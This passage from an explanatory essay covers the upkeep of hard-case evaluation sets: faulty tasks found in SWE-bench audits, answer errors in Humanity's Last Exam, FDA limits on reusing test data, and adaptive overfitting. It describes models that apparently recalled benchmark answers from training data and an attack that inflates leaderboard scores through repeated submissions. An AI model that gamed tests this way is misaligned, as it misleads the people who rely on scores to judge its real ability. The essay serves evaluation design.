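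Their objection is especially serious for a release gate, which is meant to test whether a new version is better than the one whose failures make up the set. It is less serious if the gate also includes a representative sample and counts negative flips, because lost skills would then show up.

Bowman and Dahl see a place for competitions that compare how hard several systems are to fool. Nie and colleagues similarly suggest measuring a model's quality by how often writers fool it, provided that the writers and passages stay comparable. Their own passages changed between rounds 2 and 3, when the researchers added new kinds of text. This raised the confirmed error rate slightly, from 8.1 to 8.6 percent. On Wikipedia passages alone, the rate fell to 6.9 percent.

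## SWE-bench Verified, where many of the remaining hard tasks were faulty

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that AI developers have used since 2024 to compare their coding models. The tasks were chosen without regard to whether models had failed them, but as models improved, the tasks they still failed became a set of hard cases in practice. OpenAI had engineers check the tasks that models failed most persistently, and the engineers found that more than half were faulty.

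### How the benchmark grades a fix

Each task is based on a problem that someone reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and the project's programmers later fixed. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own fix. The benchmark then runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Tests in the second group already passed on the old code and should still pass, so they catch regressions. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

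Grading by tests needs no human judge, but the projects' programmers wrote the tests to check their own fixes. As a result, some tests in the original SWE-bench (2023) rejected other correct fixes. Some task descriptions were also ambiguous. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a smaller set that people had screened for these faults. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers did the screening, with three reviewing each task. They started with 1,699 tasks and kept 500.

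The research organisation Epoch AI later estimated that only 5 to 10 percent of the 500 tasks, or 25 to 50, were flawed. It reasoned that the projects' maintainers had accepted every original fix and that three reviewers had approved every task.

### The audit of 138 tasks

In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the tasks were limiting scores. The company selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they reported.

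The engineers found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks. The task counts in the table follow from OpenAI's percentages.

| Fault | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on details that a correct fix does not need | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for features that the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

In one task, the model has to change pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can draw diagrams of it. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. A model that gets the diagrams right but gives its function a different name fails before the tests check any diagrams. In another task, the original programmers had fixed three problems at once, and the tests check all three, though the description covers only one.

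The 82 faulty tasks make up 16 percent of the benchmark, well above Epoch's estimate. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. A maintainer's approval shows that one fix was good, but not that the tests would accept other good fixes. The reviewers in 2024 looked at the tests, but this kind of fault is easy to miss when reading a test next to the fix it was written for.

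If no model could pass any of the 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6 percent, less than three points above the best result. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

### What the models had already seen

Some models did pass tasks that should have been nearly impossible. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one, which involves the software Django, the tests require a setting called `edit_only` that the description does not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it added the setting based on its knowledge of a later version of Django.

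This is leakage, in which information about test items gets into a model's training data. The Django example is a mild case, because the model may only have been trained on the public release notes, which many programmers have read. To look for stronger evidence, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the descriptions, fixes and tests, and had it question three models from different companies for up to 15 turns per task. A second model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. Given only a task's ID number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the original fix. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word, and GPT-5.2 produced an exact fix from part of the description.

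All three had therefore seen at least some of the tasks. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks leaked and gives no figures for its claim that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, so it's hard to tell how much of the 80.9 percent came from leakage.

Leakage probably helps most on the faulty tasks. A model has little chance of guessing the function's name in the pylint task unless it has seen the fix, but the task is easy if it remembers the fix. A developer could therefore keep a few impossible cases out of the score but still run them, because a system that suddenly starts passing them has probably seen the answers.

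OpenAI recommends protecting published tests with passwords and adding canary strings, which are unique markers that let developers find the tests and remove them from training data. A private set can also leak into training data. If the firm with the German invoice retrains its document-reading model on last year's mail, that mail may include the test invoice.

### Why errors collect among the unsolved cases

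Even a carefully made set contains some faulty tasks, and they make up a larger share of the failures as systems improve. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 tasks are faulty and no system can pass them. A model that solves 90 percent of the 970 sound tasks fails the other 97, plus the 30 faulty ones. The table shows how these numbers change as the model improves.

| Sound tasks solved | Sound tasks failed | Faulty tasks failed | Faulty share of failures |
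|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 485 | 30 | 6% |
| 90% | 97 | 30 | 24% |
| 99% | about 10 | 30 | 76% |
| 99.9% | about 1 | 30 | 97% |

In general, if f is the faulty share of the set and a is the share of sound tasks that the model solves, then

faulty share of failures = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − a))

Between the second and third rows, the model's real errors fall by 90%, but its total failures fall only from 127 to about 40. Anyone who looks only at the score will think that progress has slowed. Engineers who study the 40 failures to decide what to improve next will spend three quarters of their time on faulty tasks, from which they can learn nothing.

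A hard-case set has this problem from the start. If a developer builds one from the 127 failures of the 90 percent model, 24 percent of its cases are faulty, compared with only 3 percent of the original tasks. If a candidate must pass every case to be released, one impossible case blocks every release.

### The replacement benchmark

In February OpenAI had recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which uses longer and more realistic tasks. By July 2026 it had audited that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

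This time an automated filter checked the tasks in the whole public set, along with the models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI reviewed these in two ways. In one, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each flagged task and formed a view before seeing the filter's analysis. They counted 249 broken tasks, or 34.1 percent.

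The Decoder describes a task whose instructions asked for a single space where the hidden test expected two. Following the instructions meant failing.

OpenAI also found the opposite fault, tests so lenient that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4 percent of all the tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1 percent. A review that covers only failures is likely to miss such tasks, because models pass them.

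The results also show that models can pass some "broken" tasks. A model that scores 80.3 percent fails 144 tasks, so it passed at least 105 of the 249 that the engineers rejected. Lenient tests explain at most 69 of those, which leaves at least 36 with some other fault. The model may have guessed what the tests required, or remembered it. OpenAI found leakage here too, but less of it. The table above, with its 30 tasks that nobody can pass, is therefore too simple, because real faults both raise and lower scores.

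OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and called for experienced developers to write new benchmarks. Scale AI, which built SWE-Bench Pro, does not appear to have replied publicly.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Both coding benchmarks reuse tests from old software projects, so their faults might be peculiar to that source. In contrast, experts wrote the 2,500 academic questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) specifically to test language models. A question could go forward only if leading models failed it or, if it was multiple choice, did worse on average than guessing. About 70,000 attempts produced 13,000 questions that met this condition, and reviewers chose the final set from these. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

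Like other filters that select for models' failures, this one lets wrong stored answers through. Suppose 3 percent of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong stored answer and the models failed all of these. They would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 that passed the filter, or 16 percent. Human reviewers would have to find them, but The Decoder reports that the reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

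*About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes a check of the exam's chemistry and biology questions by FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientific research. FutureHouse used a search agent and independent experts to compare the stored answers to 321 text-only questions with the published literature. The literature contradicted about 30 percent of the answers and supported about half. The remaining fifth depended on interpretation.

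The makers responded with their own expert review. According to *Humanity’s Last Exam* (2026), an online summary of the benchmark, experts disagreed with 15.4 percent of the answers overall and with 18 percent in biology, chemistry and health. The makers consider this normal for expert-level questions. They calculated that the 18 percent would rise to 25 percent if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, so much of the dispute with FutureHouse is about how many experts have to object. Neither review covered the questions that the models had answered correctly at submission, so the reviews can't show how much of the error rate came from the filter and how much from the difficulty of the subjects.

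*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions, accepting 668 unchanged, revising 1,143 and marking 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions changed only the worked solution, which does not affect the score. After the revisions, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 33 to 43 percent on all the text questions, and from 14 to 52 percent on those with a corrected question or answer. These increases imply that about a quarter of the text questions needed such a correction, which is close to FutureHouse's figure for chemistry and biology.

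The corrections raised the scores of all seven models in the published results by 8 to 12 points but didn't change their ranking. The faulty test therefore worked fairly well for choosing the best model, but a shift of ten points could decide whether a model passes a release gate with a fixed pass mark.

Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, which makes some of the models they tested. They also used answers from leading models as evidence in the review. Experts made the final decisions, but if the models' answers influenced them, the corrected answer key may match those answers slightly too often.

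### How to maintain a set of hard cases

The independent check before a case enters the set should have a second person solve the case without seeing the stored solution, then run the grader on the result. If a correct solution fails, the grader needs repair. Confirming that the grader accepts the stored solution is not enough, since the pylint tests accept theirs because the same programmers wrote both.

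The developer should review a case again when every system fails it, and should decide in advance what triggers the review, such as failure in every run for three releases. Reviewing failures is an efficient way to find faulty cases. The 2024 screening took about 5,100 individual reviews and still let at least 82 faulty tasks through. OpenAI found those 82 with about 830 reviews, plus the re-checks. However, it selected tasks by the failures of a single model, and using another model might have led it to different tasks. The developer should also review a random sample of the cases that every system passes, to look for tests that are too lenient.

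Besides re-running older systems after a change, the developer should give the set a new version number, because small differences between versions can noticeably change scores. Epoch AI uses only the 484 SWE-bench Verified tasks that it has validated on its own computers. A model that solves 400 of the full 500 could score from 79.3 to 82.6 percent on those 484, depending on how many of the 16 excluded tasks it solves. That range is more than half the gain that the best models made in the six months before OpenAI's audit.

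The developer should also record why a case changed or left the set, as Zhai and colleagues do. For each revised question, they note which part was wrong, which of 19 types of error it was, and what they changed. They keep the 689 uncertain questions and record the reason for the doubt and the kind of expert who could settle it.

Repairing a faulty case is usually better than removing it. For example, the pylint tests could check the finished diagram without importing a function by name. Repair matters more for a case that came from an accident or a security breach, because the failure happened even if the first test for it was badly written.

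### When "faulty" is a convenient verdict

A developer whose system fails a case has a reason to find fault with the case, because removing failed cases can raise the score considerably. A model that solves 400 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified scores 80 percent. Removing the 82 faulty tasks would raise its score to 96 percent if it had failed all of them, or to 88 percent if it had solved 31.

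Those removals would be justified, but honest reviewers can also remove sound cases by mistake. Suppose each release candidate fails four sound cases, and the team reviews only those and wrongly calls a sound case faulty one time in five. After ten releases, it will have removed about eight sound cases, all of which some candidate had failed, so the set becomes easier where the systems are weak.

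OpenAI had an interest in the outcome of its audits because it sells coding models that these benchmarks rank, and it chose both the engineers and the standard of proof. But it named individual tasks so that anyone can check them, and it gave up both benchmarks when it could have reported a higher score on a trimmed set. Its claims about private tests are harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI plausibly blamed the test set for GPT-5.5's low score on hate, but nobody outside the company can inspect the prompts.

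Some precautions would make it harder to remove valid cases. The developer can write down what counts as a fault before running the candidate. The reviewers can come from outside the team that wants to release, and they can judge a mix of failed and passed cases without knowing which are which. The developer can publish the score with and without the removed cases.

It also helps to decide separately whether to approve a release and whether a case is faulty. If a manager believes a case is faulty and the release can't wait, she can sign an exception for that release. The case stays in the set and counts against the next candidate until independent reviewers decide whether it is faulty.

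## Medical imaging, where regulators limit the reuse of test data

A test set can become less reliable even if every case in it is sound, because developers gradually learn what it takes to pass. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical software can go on sale, addresses this in its guidance on computer-assisted detection software, which marks suspicious spots on a scan for a doctor to examine. The agency welcomes difficult test cases but discourages manufacturers from using the same ones repeatedly, which seems to be an argument against keeping a permanent set.

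The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* covers studies of doctors who use computer-assisted detection software. A companion document, the FDA's *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data*, includes guidance on testing the software by itself. The current versions of both date from 28 September 2022. Both are recommendations, so a manufacturer can propose another approach that satisfies the law.

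### Test sets with extra difficult cases

Most people who have a screening scan are healthy. If five in 1,000 have cancer, a study needs about 20,000 randomly chosen patients to include 100 cancers. The FDA therefore lets manufacturers enrich a test set with patients who have the disease. They can also add cases that doctors find difficult, which the agency calls stress testing. For example, a test of software meant to find polyps of all sizes might include an unusually large number of small ones. The difficult cases must still come from the kinds of patients the software is meant for.

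The FDA considers it inappropriate to enrich a test set with cases chosen by how the software itself performed on them. A manufacturer could otherwise overstate its product's accuracy by filling the set with difficult scans that the product happens to read well. Choosing scans the product misread would understate its accuracy, so a hard-case set would be poor evidence of accuracy in the clinic.

Enrichment also limits what a manufacturer can claim from the results. Suppose a test detects 90 percent of cancers and clears 90 percent of healthy patients. In a study where half the patients have cancer, 90 percent of the test's positive results are correct, compared with only about 4 percent in a screening programme where five in 1,000 people have cancer. The FDA notes that correcting for this requires an estimate from outside the study of how common the disease is.

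Stress testing can also exaggerate the software's benefit. Suppose the software raises doctors' detection of small polyps from 60 to 80 percent and of large ones from 95 to 96 percent. If a tenth of polyps are small, overall detection improves by 2.9 percentage points, but in a study where half are small, it improves by 10.5 points. Doctors may also read scans differently once they realise that an unusually large number of patients in the study are ill.

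The FDA suggests reporting results for an enriched set alongside those for consecutive cases, meaning every eligible patient at each hospital in order. The enriched set shows how the software handles difficult scans, and the consecutive cases give a better estimate of how it will perform in practice. OpenAI similarly separates its hard prompts from its replays of ordinary conversations.

### How the FDA limits reuse

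The FDA encourages manufacturers to test every new or retrained algorithm on newly collected cases. It accepts that these are hard to obtain, so a manufacturer can ask to reuse some if it shows that this will not unreasonably bias the results. The recommended controls are:

- Draw the test cases at random from a larger database that grows over time.
- Retire scans made with equipment or methods that hospitals no longer use.
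- Set a small, fixed limit on the number of times each case can be used.
- Let only the assessment team see the data, and give developers nothing more than summary results.
- Log who used the data, under what conditions and with what result, including results that never go to the FDA.
- Recruit new doctors for each new study of how doctors read the scans.

The agency does not specify the size of the database or the limit on reuse. If a manufacturer draws 500 scans from a pool of 5,000 for each test, any two draws will share about 50 scans. A developer who has tuned the software to the first 500 would gain an unfair advantage on only a tenth of the next test.

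The FDA also wants separate results for reused and new cases. Suppose the software gets 97 percent right on 200 reused scans and 85 percent right on 100 new ones. Chance is unlikely to explain the 12-point gap, since the margin of error is about seven points, but the new scans might just be harder. Testing an older version that nobody has tuned to the reused scans would help check this, because it should show a similar gap between the two groups only if the new scans are harder.

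### A release gate that a manufacturer agrees in advance

A manufacturer normally needs the FDA's permission again before making a significant change to its software. But its first application can include a predetermined change control plan, which describes specific changes and how the manufacturer will test them. It can then make those changes later without another application. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, dates from 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review, and replaced a version from December 2024. The FDA Group, which publishes a newsletter on the agency, reports that the update removed references to AI policy from the Biden administration.

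In the December 2024 version, the FDA asked manufacturers to set the pass criteria in advance and to state that, if a change failed and they could not resolve the failure, they would record it and not make the change. They could test again if they traced the failure to something unrelated to the plan. These requirements are stricter than any rule OpenAI has published for its own releases. A manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan can face legal action, including seizure of the product.

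Under the plan, the manufacturer has to compare each new version with both the original and the previous version. If it compared each version only with the previous one and allowed a loss of up to two points each time, five updates could make the software ten points worse without failing a test.

The FDA also asked which known challenging scenarios a manufacturer would test, so a plan could include a hard-case set. It asked how the manufacturer would prevent bias if it reused test data. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) lists separate, protected test sets and controls on overfitting among the features of a plan that complies with the August version.

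### How results give away the test

A program can overfit to test cases even when they are kept out of its training data. For example, a developer might make 100 small changes to a detection program, test each on the same 500 scans and keep those that raise the score. Some of the kept changes help only by luck on these particular scans, so the final program is partly fitted to them even though the developer never sees them.

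Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, developed a remedy for this problem, which they call adaptive data analysis. An analysis is adaptive if earlier results influence what the analyst tries next. For n test cases and k successive decisions, the worst-case gap between a measured score and the true one grows roughly as follows:

choices fixed in advance: √(ln k / n)

choices that depend on earlier results: √(k / n)

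With 500 cases and 100 decisions, and ignoring constants, the first expression gives √(4.6/500) ≈ 0.10 and the second gives √(100/500) ≈ 0.45. These are worst cases, and ordinary development usually does much less damage.

The difference comes from the number of programs that the developer might end up testing. For a single program chosen before the test, the measured score is unlikely to be far from the true one. With N possible programs, there are N chances for a misleading score. A standard inequality gives a bound that holds for all of them at once with 95 percent confidence:

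gap ≤ √(ln(40N) / 2n)

If the developer fixes 100 programs in advance, N is 100 and the bound is about 9 percentage points. If the developer chooses each program after learning whether the previous one passed, every test has two possible next steps, so 100 tests allow about 2¹⁰⁰ paths and the bound rises to 27 points.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a deliberate attack that inflates a test score through repeated submissions. For example, an attacker who has never seen the scans could submit 100 lists of random answers, "tumour" or "no tumour", and learn the total score of each. The attacker then reverses all the answers in any list that scores below 50 percent and takes a majority vote of the 100 lists for each scan. On 500 scans, this vote would get about 64 percent right on average, although it would do no better than random guessing on new scans. Choosing the best of the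 100 lists would give about 56 percent.

### Two ways to reuse a held-out set

Dwork and colleagues propose placing a program between the developer and the held-out set. It works like this:

1. The developer submits a model, and the program scores it on both the training data and the held-out data.
2. If the two scores are close, the program returns the training score, so the developer learns almost nothing new about the held-out cases.
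3. If the scores differ by more than a threshold, the program returns the held-out score with a little random noise added.
4. Each answer of that second kind uses up part of a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the held-out set has to be replaced.

The threshold also varies slightly at random, which makes it hard to work out the exact score by submitting many similar models. If the threshold is four points, a model that scores 93 percent in training and 91 percent on the held-out set gets the answer 93. One that scores 97 and 88 gets an answer near 88, and the developer learns that the model has overfitted.

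To test the method, Dwork and colleagues generated data with random labels, so no model could truly beat 50 percent accuracy. Their simulated analyst chose 500 of 10,000 variables that seemed to predict the label in both the training and the held-out data. The resulting classifier scored about 63 percent on the held-out set with ordinary reuse, but its reported score stayed close to the true 50 percent with the protective program.

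The program makes results less precise because it can hide a difference smaller than the threshold. Its mathematical guarantees need a large held-out set and offer little protection when the set has only a few hundred cases.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder is a simpler method, designed for competitions in which people repeatedly submit models to a leaderboard. It reports a new score only if the model beats the previous best score by a set margin, and it rounds the new score to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best score.

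If the best reported score is 90 percent and the margin is one point, a model that scores 90.6 is reported as 90, and one that scores 91.4 is reported as 91. This defeats the random-list attack, because most lists produce the same reported score and the attacker cannot tell which ones scored well by chance.

Another version sets the margin by how much the two models disagree. If exactly one of them is right on 20 of the 500 scans, the new model must get more than about √20, or 4.5, more scans right than the old one. Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the best reported score grows roughly as (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3). With 500 cases, and again ignoring constants, this is 0.28 for 100 submissions and only 0.31 for 10,000.

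The Ladder is less suitable as the only output of a release gate, because it gives the same answer whether a model's performance gets much worse or stays the same. A developer could use it for feedback during development and leave the release decision to a separate team that sees every drop in performance.

### Experiments by FDA researchers

Gossmann, Pezeshk and Sahiner (2018), a team including FDA researchers, simulated developers who updated a medical algorithm and tested it repeatedly on the same data. The algorithm became overfitted to the test data even when the developers saw only one overall performance figure each time. Dwork and colleagues' method substantially reduced the overfitting but made each result slightly more uncertain. The simulations show that repeated testing can cause overfitting under realistic-looking conditions, but they don't measure how much overfitting there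 is in products already on sale.

In *Sequential Algorithmic Modification with Test Data Reuse* (2022), Feng, Pennello and colleagues, several of them at the FDA, studied how to approve a series of updates without replacing the test set each time. The usual precaution is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk of a wrong approval among all the tests. With a total risk of 5 percent and 20 updates, each test is allowed a 0.25 percent risk. For a typical one-sided test, detecting the same improvement takes about twice as many cases as it would at 5 percent.

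Feng and colleagues found this unnecessarily strict when most updates are beneficial or resemble one another. In their methods, when an update passes, its share of the permitted risk can be transferred to later tests, and the calculation accounts for the similarity between successive versions. In their experiments, these methods approved significantly more good updates than earlier methods did, while still controlling the risk of approving harmful ones. A manufacturer might therefore be able to reuse its test data more than the FDA's advice to collect new cases suggests, but it has to plan the statistics before it starts.

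### What developers lose when they see only pass or fail

A test wears out faster the more its owner reveals. Information theorists measure this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The table shows the most a developer can learn from one run on 200 cases.

| What the developer sees | Possible results | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
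| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 bit |
| Number of cases passed | 201 | 7.7 bits |
| Which cases passed | 2²⁰⁰ | 200 bits |

Pass-or-fail results often reveal even less than the table suggests. If a developer submits candidates until one passes, every earlier result is a failure, so only one sequence of results can precede each attempt. For 100 attempts on 500 cases, the bound is the same 9 points as for 100 programs fixed in advance. If the developer continues through ten successful releases, the passes can occur on many different attempts, and the bound rises to just under 20 points.

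But an engineer who learns only that a candidate failed cannot tell whether it missed a tumour or loaded a scan upside down. She has to guess at the fix, which may take many more attempts and use up the test anyway. She also cannot point out that a stored answer is wrong, as OpenAI's engineers did with the coding tasks. Someone independent has to review the failures for her.

As a compromise, the assessment team could name the type of failure, such as "small nodules near the heart", and keep the scan secret. It could also move one failed case at a time to an open set for engineers to study, and replace it with a new secret case of the same kind. The growing open set could still catch old mistakes that return, while the secret set would test whether repairs work on similar cases.

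This arrangement needs a steady supply of new cases. Hospitals produce new scans of common diseases every day, so an imaging company can often replace the test cases it reveals. A developer with only one recorded crash or security breach would have to write variations of it, and these may reflect the developer's assumptions about what went wrong.

### The rebuilt ImageNet and CIFAR-10 tests

Researchers in image classification had used the same public tests for years, so if repeated testing usually caused severe overfitting, it should have shown up there. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They collected new photographs, following the original ImageNet and CIFAR-10 procedures as closely as they could, and ran existing classifiers on them.

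Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet test than on the old one, and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10, but the classifiers ranked in almost the same order. Each additional point on the old test went with about 1.1 additional points on the new one for ImageNet and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10.

Test reuse can't easily explain this pattern. Later classifiers benefited from more years of published results on the old tests, so if reuse had inflated their scores, they should have lost the most accuracy on new photographs, but they generally lost the least. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they instead selected the photographs whose labels human checkers agreed on most, accuracy on the new ImageNet photographs was slightly higher than on the original test.

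Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later found that errors in estimating how often the checkers agreed had made the new ImageNet test harder than intended. After they corrected for this, only about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined more than 100 machine-learning competitions on Kaggle and found little evidence of substantial overfitting from repeated submissions.

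One likely reason is that successive models make many of the same mistakes. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) found that ImageNet classifiers agreed with one another much more than expected from their accuracies alone. Testing a hundred similar models therefore gives fewer than a hundred independent chances of a lucky score, so the worst-case formulas overestimate the risk.

### Whether this reassurance applies to a small set of known failures

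The reassurance applies only partly to a hard-case set, mainly because developers use such a set differently. The standard ImageNet test has 50,000 photographs, and researchers mostly compared overall accuracy on it. A team with 200 recorded failures reads each one and looks for a repair. If a candidate fails four cases in a single run, the team could add four narrow rules that bring its score to 100 percent without improving it on anything else.

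The counting argument supports the same warning. When developers see the result for every case, one run on n cases has 2ⁿ possible results. Putting N = 2ⁿ into the formula gives a bound of at least √(ln 2 / 2), or 59 percentage points, however large the set is. Adding cases therefore does not restore the protection if developers study all of them. The bound also assumes a random sample, which known failures are not. However, this bound is again a worst case, and a repair that addresses the cause of a failure can generalise well, as some of Anthropic's training against blackmail did.

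A stable ranking is also little help to a release gate with a fixed pass mark, as the corrected exam scores showed. If accuracy drops by 12 points on new cases, a candidate that just meets a 90 percent pass mark will get only 78 percent of the new cases right.

The FDA's limits on reusing test data do not conflict with keeping failures permanently, because the two serve different purposes. A developer can test every version on an old failure to check whether the mistake has come back. Once engineers have studied that case, however, passing it is no longer independent evidence of accuracy. To measure accuracy, the developer needs cases the engineers have not seen, and has to replace them as their results shape later versions.
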